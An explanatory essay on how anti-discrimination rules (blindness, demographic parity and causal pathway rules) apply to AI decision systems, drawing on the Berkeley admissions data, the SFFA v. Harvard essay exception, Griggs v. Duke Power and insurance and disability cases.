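# Rules that let a protected attribute affect an AI decision only through permitted causal pathways

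## What it means for a trait to count only through a permitted route

Discrimination law restricts how employers, lenders, universities and public bodies may use personal traits such as race, sex, age and disability, known as protected attributes, when they make decisions about people. Some rules ban any use of a protected attribute, while others let it affect the decision only through a specified route, such as a quality of character shown in an applicant's essay or a qualification that the job requires. Organisations now use AI systems for many of these decisions, and someone has to check whether the systems keep to the permitted route.

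Two applicants to a university, one Black and one white, both write about hardship. The Black applicant describes keeping up his studies through years of racist abuse at school. The white applicant describes nursing a sick parent while holding down a job. The university's rule lets admissions readers reward the perseverance in each essay but forbids them to give credit for race itself. Race can still affect the decision, because the Black applicant would probably not have faced that abuse had he been white. But it does so only through perseverance, and any applicant who showed as much would earn the same credit. When the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, it still allowed universities to consider essays of this kind.

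### Three kinds of rule

A blindness rule requires the decision-maker to leave out the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual technical version, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use the attribute. An inspector can check compliance by reading the list of inputs.

The simplest equal-outcome rule, which computer scientists call demographic parity, requires the share of people who get a favourable decision to be the same in every group. If A stands for the attribute and Ŷ for the decision, the requirement is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The university would have to admit Black and white applicants at equal rates whatever their essays showed. To check this, an inspector needs only the decisions and each person's group.

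A pathway rule lets a protected attribute affect a decision through some causal pathways but not others. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's attribute been different along the unfair pathways, with its effects along the fair pathways left unchanged.

A list of inputs or a table of outcomes can't show whether someone has obeyed a pathway rule. An admissions reader who gives points for perseverance follows the rule and one who quietly gives points for race breaks it, yet both could read the same files and, in a given year, admit the same people.

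### Why deleting the attribute does not work

Withholding an applicant's race from a system prevents it from rewarding race directly. In practice, though, this leaves in place some influence of race that a pathway rule forbids and removes some that it permits.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data removes too little, because other information carries the same signal. A variable that reveals something about the attribute but has no accepted relevance of its own, such as a name or a postcode, is a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a single feature can be revealing, such as the name on a résumé, and that several features can reveal gender in combination, such as those in a person's browsing history. Removing the obvious proxies doesn't fully solve the problem. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used nine AI language models to examine 620 de-identified résumés.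 Earlier work had found that most of the remaining information about applicants' backgrounds came from the languages they listed, so the experiment kept those identical across all variants. Applicants' backgrounds were still recoverable from the rest of the text at an overall rate of 0.757.

There is some evidence that AI systems use protected attributes that can be recovered from other data, although a system might not use an attribute just because it is recoverable. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) cites work in which subtle cultural markers in anonymised résumés still produced disparities between groups when language models assisted with hiring.

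Deleting more information about the attribute can remove too much. Someone who strips the Black applicant's essay of every trace of race must cut the account of the abuse, and with it the evidence of perseverance that the reader should reward under the rule. Chiappa and Gillam argue more generally that anyone who drops the attribute, or removes all information about it from the data, assumes that all of its influence is unfair. Under a pathway rule, some of that influence is permitted. Often the same sentence is evidence of both the attribute and a quality that should count. "I founded the Black students' society" is evidence of both race and initiative, and redaction can't separate the two.

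### A small causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Four variables are enough for the university: the attribute (race), a qualification (the perseverance an essay shows), a proxy (the applicant's name) and the decision. A chain of arrows from the attribute to the decision is a pathway, and this graph has three of them:

- race → perseverance → decision
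- race → name → decision
- race → decision

Perseverance is a mediator, meaning a variable that the attribute influences and that in turn influences the decision. The name occupies the same position in the graph. The rule distinguishes the two by accepting perseverance as relevant to admission and treating the name as irrelevant. The pathway through perseverance is therefore a permitted pathway, while the pathway through the name and the direct arrow from the attribute to the decision are forbidden pathways.

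An arrow means that one variable influences another, not just that the two vary together. Suppose applicants with moving essays get in more often. The admissions reader may be rewarding perseverance, or may be impressed by well-known schools that coach their pupils to write moving essays. In the second case, the school is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. An intervention can distinguish these explanations. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which cuts every arrow that normally leads into it, and then letting everything downstream respond. Here, that would mean putting a different essay into the same file, with the same school listed, and seeing whether the decision changes.

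A counterfactual goes further and describes what would have happened to a particular applicant if one thing had been different. Kusner and colleagues describe a three-step calculation and illustrate it with an insurer and a red car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to buy red cars, for reasons unrelated to driving, but have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer can observe the car but not the driver's aggression.

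Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver's taste for red equals his aggression, plus 2 if he belongs to the group. A member of the group has a taste of 3.

1. Work back from the evidence to what is hidden. His aggression must be 1.
2. Change the attribute, so that he no longer belongs to the group, and leave his aggression alone.
3. Run the equation forward again. His taste for red is now 1.

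An insurer that prices on taste for red would have charged this driver less had his race been different, even though he would have driven the same way. The insurer created this unfairness by obeying the blindness rule and leaving race out. If it had also used race, it could have subtracted the 2 and priced on aggression alone. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model, an ordinary regression on both variables does this. But the calculation relies on the equation in the first line, which an insurer rarely knows, and Kusner and colleagues call specifying such equations a strong assumption.

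Under their own standard of fairness, the attribute must not affect the decision by any route. The simplest way to meet this standard is to use only variables that the attribute does not influence, which would rule out the credit for perseverance in the essay. Chiappa and Gillam thought this went too far, so they proposed a narrower standard and used the Berkeley case to make the point.

### Berkeley, 1973

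In the autumn of 1973, the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 percent of its 8,442 male applicants and about 35 percent of its 4,321 female applicants. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) tested allegations of bias in these decisions. If men and women had been admitted at the same rate across the campus, 277 more women would have got in, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

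At Berkeley, the faculty of each department largely decide whom to admit, so the investigators looked for the departments responsible for the overall shortfall of 277 women. They could test 85 of the 101 departments. Four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. The overall shortfall of women largely disappeared in this department-level comparison.

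The explanation lay in where people had applied. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 percent of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to be the harder ones to enter. The six largest departments show the pattern, in figures that Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, reprint in their statistics textbook:

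| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments but at a much lower rate overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Departments A and B admitted more than 60 percent of their applicants, and just over half of the men applied to one of those two, compared with only 7 percent of the women.

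Bickel and colleagues then recalculated the expected number of women admitted, department by department. The total was about 1,433, and Berkeley had admitted 1,493, a small but statistically significant surplus. They concluded that the campus had not discriminated against women applicants. They also noted that the total can hide imbalances within departments, since one department admitting 50 too few women and another admitting 50 too many would cancel out.

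In a causal graph of the Berkeley case, one arrow runs from sex to department choice, another from department choice to the admission decision, and possibly a third from sex directly to the decision. Department choice is the mediator. Comparing men and women within each department is meant to block the path through the mediator and isolate any direct effect of sex, and that comparison showed no sign of a direct effect against women. Berkeley's admissions therefore satisfy a rule that permits sex to influence decisions through department choice.

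Whether the rule should permit influence through department choice is disputed. Chiappa and Gillam say that this influence is not unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) replies, in effect, that the outcome can still be judged unfair because of what shaped the choice, and it draws on the 1975 article itself. Bickel and colleagues had written that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. The departments that required more mathematics were on the whole easier to enter, and fewer women had the preparation. The university could also have influenced the choice. If women avoided a department because it had a reputation for treating them badly, that influence would also run through department choice, and few people would want to excuse it. Admissions figures cannot show whether influence through a mediator is justifiable,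 which *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) treats as the core issue in such cases.

The direct arrow is also disputed, and this dispute is more troubling for anyone testing compliance because it remains even when everybody agrees on which pathway is permitted. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women applying in a given discipline were equally qualified. If the few women who applied to engineering were better than the men, equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal raised a related objection that some confounder, such as the applicant's state of residence, might influence both the choice of department and the decision. For example, a hypothetical department admits 60 percent of local men, 40 percent of men from elsewhere, 40 percent of local women and 20 percent of women from elsewhere. It treats women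 worse, but if all the men who apply come from elsewhere and all the women are local, both sexes are admitted at 40 percent and a table of admission rates by sex shows no difference.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, reanalysed the six largest departments, allowing for a hidden confounder of this kind. If sex has no direct influence on the decision, the recorded frequencies must satisfy certain inequalities, whatever the confounder is. Under their assumptions, a violation would have established unfairness. They drew a million sets of frequencies consistent with the Berkeley data, and all of them satisfied the inequalities. Because the figures could have arisen with or without direct influence, they conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from the data available.

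### Learned models and activations

The Berkeley investigators had a table with separate columns for sex, department and decision, but an AI system that reads applications provides no such table. It is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which a modern language model has billions. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than chosen by a programmer. The procedure starts from roughly random values, compares the network's outputs with examples of what the developer wants, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The result is a learned model. When it processes an essay, it converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and transforms the numbers from the layer before. The numbers computed along the way are called activations,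 and the last of them determine the score or words that the network produces.

A lawyer studying a human admissions office can ask for its handbook and scoring sheet. The nearest equivalent for a learned model is the file of weights, which is a complete record of the computation, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it. It has no line about perseverance or race. If the network represents either of them at all, it probably does so as a pattern spread over many activations, which may also help represent other things. The developer can print out every number and still not know whether a high score came through perseverance or through the applicant's name. But the model is easier to study than the Berkeley faculty were in one respect, because an engineer can run it twice on the same application with one thing changed, in either the text or the activations.

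## When a trait may count only through what is shown about the person

### Changing one thing at a time

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. American judges look for it much as an engineer tests a model, by changing one thing and asking whether the outcome changes. *The Future of Employment Discrimination and Diverse Workplaces* (2024) describes it as one of two basic theories of discrimination under Title VII, the federal statute on employment. The other, disparate impact, covers neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification.

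The best-known modern statement of the test is in the Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). A Georgia county fired Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. Title VII does not mention sexual orientation, so he had to argue that the county fired him because of his sex. The Court told judges to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, that thing is a but-for cause. An outcome can have many such causes, and sex need only be one of them. The Court gave the example of a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and are alike in every other relevant way. An employer who fires only the man has punished him for something it accepts in the woman, so his sex is a but-for cause.

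The result depends on what the comparison holds fixed. In dissent, Justice Alito added a woman attracted to women and a man attracted to women. This employer fires both gay employees and keeps both straight ones, so a judge who holds orientation fixed and changes only sex sees no difference. The majority instead held fixed the sex of the people the employee was attracted to. Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Did SFFA Ban?* (2024), calls such formal tests incomplete rather than bad, because someone must first decide which cases to compare.

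Suppose a university admits a Black applicant who wrote about keeping up his studies through racist abuse. Had he been white, he would probably have written a different essay and might not have been admitted. If so, race is a but-for cause of his admission, and a judge who applied the but-for test this way would rule against a decision that the Supreme Court has said universities may make. If the judge instead changes the applicant's race but holds fixed the perseverance he showed, the outcome stays the same.

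### What the Court barred and what it allowed

The permission to count a trait only through what is shown about the person appears at the end of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), or *SFFA*. At Harvard, the first reader gave each application six scores and could consider race in the overall score. Later committees considered race again. In the last round, called the "lop", the committee trimmed its list using each student's legacy status, athletic recruitment, eligibility for financial aid and race. The University of North Carolina required its readers to consider race and let them award a substantial "plus" for it.

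The Court held that both programmes violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. It found goals such as training future leaders too vague for judges to measure, and the racial categories too crude to serve them. Harvard and North Carolina put South and East Asian applicants in one group and had no category for Middle Eastern applicants. Because places are limited, favouring some applicants disadvantaged others. The Court also objected to the assumption that students of one race think alike, and to the lack of an end date.

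The Court then said that universities could still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, whether through discrimination, inspiration or otherwise. According to the official summary, the discussion must be "concretely tied to a quality of character or unique ability" that the applicant would bring. A student who overcame discrimination can earn credit for courage and determination, and one whose heritage led her to take on a leadership role can earn it for what she would contribute. In the same passage, the Court warned universities not to use essays to rebuild the system it had just struck down.

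Written as a pathway rule, the passage looks like this:

- permitted: race → experience → quality shown in the file → decision
- forbidden: race → decision
- forbidden: race → clues in the file → reader's belief about the applicant's race → decision

Let A be race, Q the quality that the file shows, X everything else that may properly count, and Ŷ the decision. For any two races a and a′, the rule requires

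Ŷ(A = a, Q = q, X = x) = Ŷ(A = a′, Q = q, X = x).

Two applicants who show the same quality, and are alike in everything else that counts, must get the same decision. Q stands for what the file shows, so a very determined applicant whose file gives no sign of determination gets no credit for it.

### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

Suppose an admissions reader correctly believes that Black applicants have, on average, had more to overcome, and therefore gives each of them a slightly higher mark for determination. The Court forbids this, even though it resembles the permitted pathway in that race affects the decision only through the reader's estimate of a quality the university may reward.

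Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for treating a visible trait as a stand-in for a hidden one that matters. *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, illustrates it with two employers who each choose a man over a woman. The first dislikes working with women. Only the second is discriminating statistically. She has no such preference, but she knows that women take more leave on average, and she wants to recover the cost of training.

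A standard formula shows why a fair-minded person might do this. To estimate a hidden quality from imperfect evidence, the most accurate method on average is to mix the evidence with the group's average:

estimate = w × (what the file shows) + (1 − w) × (group average)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the evidence becomes more reliable. In an invented example, two applicants write essays that each deserve 7 for determination, but their groups average 6 and 5. If w is 0.6, their estimates are 6.6 and 6.2. Nothing either applicant did explains the gap of 0.4, which is 1 − w multiplied by the difference between the group averages. If better evidence raises w to 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.1.

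The *Harvard Law Review* note calls the search for better evidence about each person "individuation", and interprets the essay exception as requiring it. Similarly, car insurers used to rely on traits such as age and education to estimate driving skill, but can now measure driving directly with devices that record speed and braking. The note acknowledges that individuation costs money and can never be complete, because predicting the future requires generalising from the past.

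The law allows plenty of statistical discrimination. US airlines may not employ pilots over 65, although age is only a rough guide to eyesight and reflexes. According to the note, race is different because of what it calls the racial equality axiom, which holds that race never produces a relevant quality by itself, but only through what society does to people because of their race. In a causal graph, every path from race to character would have to pass through experience. A university that rewards race directly treats it as relevant in itself, which the axiom denies, and this is wrong even when the underlying generalisation is true. Earlier cases support part of this argument. Starr (2023) catalogued decisions on race and sex and found that the Supreme Court had repeatedly refused to let accurate statistics excuse otherwise illegal discrimination. The note's account of *SFFA* is more of a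 reconstruction. The term "statistical discrimination" never appears in the opinion, and even by the note's account, the complaint about race as a minus fits plain preference better.

An AI model trained to predict from application essays which students will do well is likely to learn to rely on group averages without anyone intending it. Training rewards accuracy, and relying on group averages reduces error when those averages differ and essays are imperfect evidence. The model can do this through proxies even if its inputs don't include race. Its developer may have to accept less accurate predictions to comply with the rule.

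### Four readings and two essays

Lawyers disagree about where the essay exception stops, and two invented essays help to compare their answers. In the *quota essay*, an applicant writes that she was the only Black student in advanced maths, that classmates said she was there to fill a quota, and that by spring she was running the study group. In the *church essay*, an applicant writes that she runs a maths group in the basement of her African Methodist Episcopal (AME) church and kept it going through a winter without heating. The AME Church is a historically Black denomination, so an informed reader will guess at her race, which the essay never mentions.

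Kohler-Hausmann considers four things the Court might have meant by acting on the basis of race. The broadest covers any decision by someone who knows or guesses the applicant's race. Under that reading, a university would have to cut the insult from the quota essay and the church's name from the other, and stop interviewing applicants. Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the majority meant this, since even the plaintiffs, Students for Fair Admissions, accepted that applicants could write about discrimination. If an AI read the applications, they would have to be redacted first, with all the failures that redaction brings.

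A narrower reading forbids race "itself" as a reason but allows it as context for something else. Sonja Starr, whose article "Admissions Essays After SFFA" appeared in the Indiana Law Journal (2025), takes roughly this view. She told Inside Higher Ed that colleges may count whatever shaped an applicant's life in a way that bears on their potential, but may not use the essay to find out the applicant's race and then give automatic credit for it. Starr considers that "a fairly clear line". Pacific Legal Foundation's *Can colleges still use race in admissions?* draws a similar line, although the foundation brings lawsuits against racial preferences. On this reading, both applicants could earn credit for what they did with their study groups.

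Starr also found that 43 of 65 highly ranked institutions had essay prompts about diversity, identity or adversity after the ruling, up from 35 the year before. In her survey of 881 students, about half of whom applied after the decision, the later applicants wrote about race slightly less than the earlier ones. Non-Hispanic white students were the only group that wrote about it more.

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the line between valuing race for its own sake and treating it as context is much less clear than Starr does. Hardly anyone rewards skin colour for its own sake. An admissions officer who favours a Black applicant usually does so because of what he assumes she has lived through, which already treats race as context. The majority accused the universities of valuing race for its own sake and, one sentence later, of stereotyping, which means inferring something else from race. Taken literally,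 a rule that allows race as context would let a reader of the church essay assume that its author had suffered racism and give her extra credit.

It is also hard to prove how race affected a decision. Kohler-Hausmann imagines files from a white applicant and an Asian applicant, both with top scores and both from immigrant families. The officer picks the Asian applicant. He may have given a bonus for race or read the same score as a sign of more grit. Economists supporting the plaintiffs told the Court that they knew of no sound statistical method for telling the two apart. Unlike the economists, an engineer can change only the stated race in a file and run an AI reader again. If the AI's rating changes, race affected it, but the engineer still would not know whether the model had added a bonus at the end or read the test score differently along the way.

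### Who supplies the generalisation

Under another of Kohler-Hausmann's readings, a decision-maker may use race as context only in ways that the applicant has put forward. The *Harvard Law Review* note defends a version of this in which assessors may evaluate a generalisation about race that the applicant offers but may not supply their own. The applicant who wrote the quota essay said what her classmates assumed about her, so assessors only have to judge whether this is believable. The applicant who wrote the church essay made no claim about race, so she can earn credit for the winter without heating but not for hardships that assessors imagine.

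The note applies its distinction strictly. The law professors Benjamin Eidelson and Deborah Hellman had proposed a hypothetical essay that they thought universities could plainly accept. Its author was the only Black student in most of his advanced classes, worried whenever he raised his hand that he would confirm "the worst stereotypes" about his ethnicity, and gained courage from the experience. The note rejects this essay because its author never identifies the stereotypes, which leaves the reader to choose them. The essay would still make sense if "Black" were replaced with "Irish". The note contrasts it with a real essay by Andrew Brennen, a Black applicant to North Carolina, who named the expectations he had defied, including the expectation that he should care only about rap music.

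This seems too strict. A reader can credit a student for speaking up while afraid without deciding which stereotype he feared. Eidelson and Hellman also point out that every applicant relies on readers to fill in details from a shared social world.

Kohler-Hausmann has a more basic objection to the whole approach. Suppose two applicants, one Black and one white, each mention their race and write that growing up in rural Wisconsin, where about 94 percent of people are white, shaped them. A reader who takes both statements seriously has to use beliefs about race that neither applicant spelled out. She also makes a judgement whether or not she treats "Black pride" and "white pride" as the same expression of pride. The note, published two years later, partly answers this objection by allowing assessors to use background knowledge when they check an applicant's story. It helps much less with deciding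 how much weight to give the story. To judge how much determination it takes to stay in a class where people call you a quota admission, a reader has to bring her own knowledge of how common and how damaging such remarks are.

This is the hardest of the four readings for an AI to satisfy. A language model learns which things tend to go together in text, and much of what it does is fill in what a writer has left unsaid. It would have to use its knowledge of racial stereotypes to judge whether the quota essay is plausible, then ignore that knowledge when scoring the church essay. An engineer could test whether it ignores the stereotypes by changing the AME church to a Lutheran one and leaving the cold basement as it is. No equally simple swap works for the quota essay, because if the author becomes the only Irish student in the class, the classmates' remark stops making sense, and a lower score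 might only reflect that.

### Why the university asked

Kohler-Hausmann's last reading concerns the design of the admissions policy. It would forbid a university from choosing a policy because of its expected effect on racial composition, and perhaps from adopting any policy without a race-neutral justification. Under this reading, the university's reason for requesting the quota and church essays matters far more than their content.

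The plaintiffs told the Court that adopting a policy solely for racial diversity would probably be a problem. But they also suggested that Harvard could drop its preferences for the children of donors and alumni, and could measure disadvantage by wealth instead of income because that would admit more Black students. If Harvard took this advice for that reason, it would break the rule. A court enforcing such a rule would also have to decide when aiming at something closely tied to race amounts to aiming at race. Justice Kavanaugh asked about a preference for descendants of slaves, and the plaintiffs' lawyer called it a very difficult question.

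To tell whether an admissions model follows this rule, an inspector would need records of how the developer chose its standard, because the finished model would not show this. Suppose the developer gradually increases the credit for adversity until the predicted class has the same racial mix as last year's. The model could then apply one standard to every essay and still break the rule, because the developer chose that standard to reproduce a racial mix.

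Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no reading works without a theory of what race is and of what equality requires in light of it, and compares the problem to a head tax, which charges everyone the same number of dollars but takes a larger share of income from the poor. Anyone who says this tax treats people equally has to explain why dollars are the right thing to equalise, and "equal credit for equal essays" needs the same kind of defence. Kohler-Hausmann also questions whether race can be separated from its social meanings, which bears on whether it can be a variable in a causal graph.

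A pathway rule can still be followed, but someone with authority must settle which pathways are permitted, and how much weight each quality deserves, before an engineer can test anything. The Court named some qualities but gave no weights. Opponents have pressed for a narrower exception. Within two weeks of the ruling, the plaintiffs wrote to 150 universities demanding that they not use essays to determine an applicant's race or to give a benefit based on it. In July 2025 a Justice Department memo implied that prompts about lived experience or overcoming obstacles might be unlawful. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Correcting the Record* (2025) accuses the department of misrepresenting the law to frighten colleges out of lawful activity.

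A violation will be hard to prove from admissions figures. *The Goose and the Gander* argues that under older Supreme Court decisions, statistics alone cannot establish a constitutional discrimination claim, so a challenger needs direct proof of intent. Calleros (2025), in *Admissions and Access to Higher Education After SFFA v. Harvard*, advises universities to adopt procedures that document how each decision stayed within the rule. An AI reader could easily produce such a record by listing each quality it credited and the sentences that supported it, but the list might not match the computation that produced the score.

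### Pensions and car insurance

The distinction between group and individual evidence is older than *SFFA*. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer took nearly 15 percent more from women's pay than from men's for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that average but ruled against the employer, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. Those women had paid extra for a longer retirement that they would not have. The employer argued that it was charging for longevity, not sex, but it had used only sex to predict longevity.

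The employer had no individual evidence, so w in the formula was zero and the result depended entirely on the group average. The Court barred the use of sex and left men and women to share the cost, without telling the employer to estimate each woman's lifespan. In *Orr v. Orr* (1979), by contrast, better evidence was already available. Alabama allowed courts to order husbands but not wives to pay alimony. The Supreme Court saw no reason to use sex as a proxy for financial need when judges already held hearings on each couple's finances.

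The European Union reached a similar rule for insurance. A 2004 directive banned sex-based differences in premiums and benefits but let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, with effect from December 2012, because an exception without a time limit defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment. The judges did not dispute the insurers' statistics. In guidelines on the ruling, the European Commission said that insurers could still use a factor correlated with sex, such as a car's engine size, if it was a true risk factor in its own right. Sex may therefore still affect a premium through the choice of car.

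As with the red cars, leaving the attribute out of a pricing model does not guarantee compliance. Suppose a large engine adds €50 a year to any driver's expected claims, and men's expected claims are €100 higher than women's for reasons unrelated to engine size. Men make up 80 percent of drivers with large engines and 30 percent of other drivers. A model that uses only engine size will charge drivers with large engines 50 + 100 × (0.8 − 0.3), or €100, more. Half of that reflects the extra risk from the engine, and the other half reflects the higher probability that the driver is a man. To separate the two, the developer needs data on sex, even though the finished model is not allowed to use it to set prices.

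### Disability and the duty to find out

US disability law goes further because it can require the decision-maker to obtain evidence about the individual. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, an employer may turn away someone whose disability poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable accommodation would remove. Federal regulations require the employer to assess that person's present ability to do the job safely, using current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. The employer must consider how long the risk would last and how severe, likely and imminent the harm could be. The approach draws on *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), in which a Florida school board had dismissed a teacher with recurring tuberculosis. The Supreme Court sent the case back for findings about the actual risk she posed.

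Disability may affect the decision through what the person can safely do, but not through the average record of people with the same diagnosis. The employer must measure how well the applicant could do the job *with* reasonable adjustments. For example, someone who cannot drive may be able to do a job if a colleague takes over its one weekly delivery.

A model that predicts accident risk from the word "epilepsy" alone cannot meet this standard, even if its predictions are accurate on average. It would need information on how often this applicant has seizures, how well treatment controls them, which tasks the job involves and what the employer could change. An admissions reader can withhold credit for a quality that an essay does not show. But an employer that lacks these facts has to get them before it rejects anyone as a threat, so an AI reader in the same position should request the missing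 evidence or pass the case to someone who can.

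## When the law excuses a disparity that runs through a legitimate factor

An employer can judge each applicant on individual evidence and still reject far more Black applicants than white ones, because what it measures is more common in one group. American employment law permits some of these disparities and forbids others, depending largely on whether the job requires what the employer measured. The Supreme Court first set out this approach in a case about a power station in North Carolina.

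### Diplomas at Dan River

Duke Power's Dan River station had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company kept Black workers in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the all-white operating departments. When it dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to transfer out. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In a separate case, 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

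The lower courts found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate when it adopted its diploma and test requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court left that finding in place but still ruled against the company. Duke Power had never properly studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted performance, and white employees without diplomas were doing their jobs well and being promoted. Chief Justice Burger called business necessity the "touchstone". If a practice excludes Black workers and the employer can't show that it relates to job performance, the practice is illegal whatever the employer intended.

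In a causal graph, the disparity runs race → schooling → diploma → job. The Court traced the first arrow to the inferior education that Black pupils had long received in segregated schools. Duke Power had not run those schools, but it had chosen to require a diploma for jobs and could not justify the requirement.

### From a disparity to a verdict

Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. A hypothetical hospital uses an AI model to score written answers from applicants for jobs as medical coders, who translate patient records into billing codes. The model passes 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants.

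A rejected Black applicant who sues must first show the disparity. Black applicants pass at half the white rate, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Judges also ask whether chance could explain the gap.

A claimant who shows a disparity must then identify the practice that causes it. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough, because it did not isolate any particular hiring practice. Congress kept that requirement in 1991 but added an exception, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995). A claimant may challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements "are not capable of separation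 for analysis", which might be true of many neural networks.

The judge asks what would happen to the gap if the hospital stopped using the model and the applicants stayed as they were. This causal question differs from the one about Berkeley because it doesn't require imagining an applicant with a different sex or race.

If she proves causation, the hospital must show that the model is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress defined neither phrase, but it put the burden of proof on the employer, which reversed another part of *Wards Cove*. The hospital would probably offer a validation study showing that high scorers make fewer coding errors. Four U.S. Supreme Court justices said in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a case about promotions left to supervisors' discretion, that such studies are not compulsory.

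The applicant can win even if the hospital's model measures something the job requires. Suppose a half-hour exercise with real records identifies equally accurate coders at the same cost, and passes 60 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants. If she proves this and the hospital refuses to switch to the exercise, the hospital is liable.

Let D(p) be the disparity that a practice p causes, and V(p) how well it serves the employer's legitimate needs. An employer whose practice causes a substantial disparity loses if it cannot show that V(p) is good enough, or if it refuses an available alternative p′ for which

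V(p′) ≥ V(p) and D(p′) < D(p).

### How this differs from a permitted pathway

The business necessity defence resembles permission for a pathway. The hospital may let race affect hiring through education and coding skill. It would struggle to defend a pathway through dialect if the model marked applicants down for phrasing that makes no difference to coding. Title VII also forbids the direct pathway from race to the hiring decision, because business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination.

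Under a causal pathway rule, a permitted pathway stays permitted however much influence runs along it, but under the law, a job-related test can become unlawful once someone develops an equally good one with a smaller gap. Judges don't calculate how much of the hospital's 30-point gap came through coding skill. Expert witnesses may use regression to hold legitimate factors fixed, but the court still rules on the practice and its alternatives. The hospital might get to keep a model that lets some dialect bias through, provided that the scores predict errors well and nobody can identify a better alternative.

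Disparate impact law can be stricter than a test of the attribute's overall effect. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam as the first step in promoting supervisors. According to the judgment, reproduced on FindLaw, 54 percent of the 48 Black candidates passed, a rate about 68 percent as high as that of white candidates. The agency then promoted 23 percent of all the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white ones, so a measure of race's total effect on promotion would have shown no disadvantage to Black candidates. The agency argued that these promotion rates made up for any problem with the exam. The Supreme Court disagreed because Title VII protects individuals, and the exam had denied some of them a chance at promotion.

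The law also limits how an employer may repair a disparity. The 1991 amendment bans employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact suit. The Court still allowed employers to consider fairness to every group when they design a test. The hospital can look for a better model before it starts hiring, but can't add points to Black applicants' scores afterwards.

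The Court extended disparate impact to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). Texas had approved tax credits for 49.7 percent of the housing units that developers proposed in areas that were less than 10 percent white, and for 37.4 percent in areas that were at least 90 percent white. A Dallas charity argued that this kept subsidised housing out of white suburbs. Justice Kennedy warned that defendants would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves if a statistical disparity were enough by itself to establish liability. He required claimants to meet a "robust causality requirement" and allowed defendants to explain the interests their policies served. The charity then lost in the trial court, partly because it had not identified a specific policy that produced the gap.

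### Rules that name the factor

Some statutes list the acceptable factors. Under the Equal Pay Act of 1963, an employer that pays a woman less than a man for equal work must prove that the difference comes from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of production, or "any other factor other than sex". Appeals courts disagree about how much the last phrase covers.

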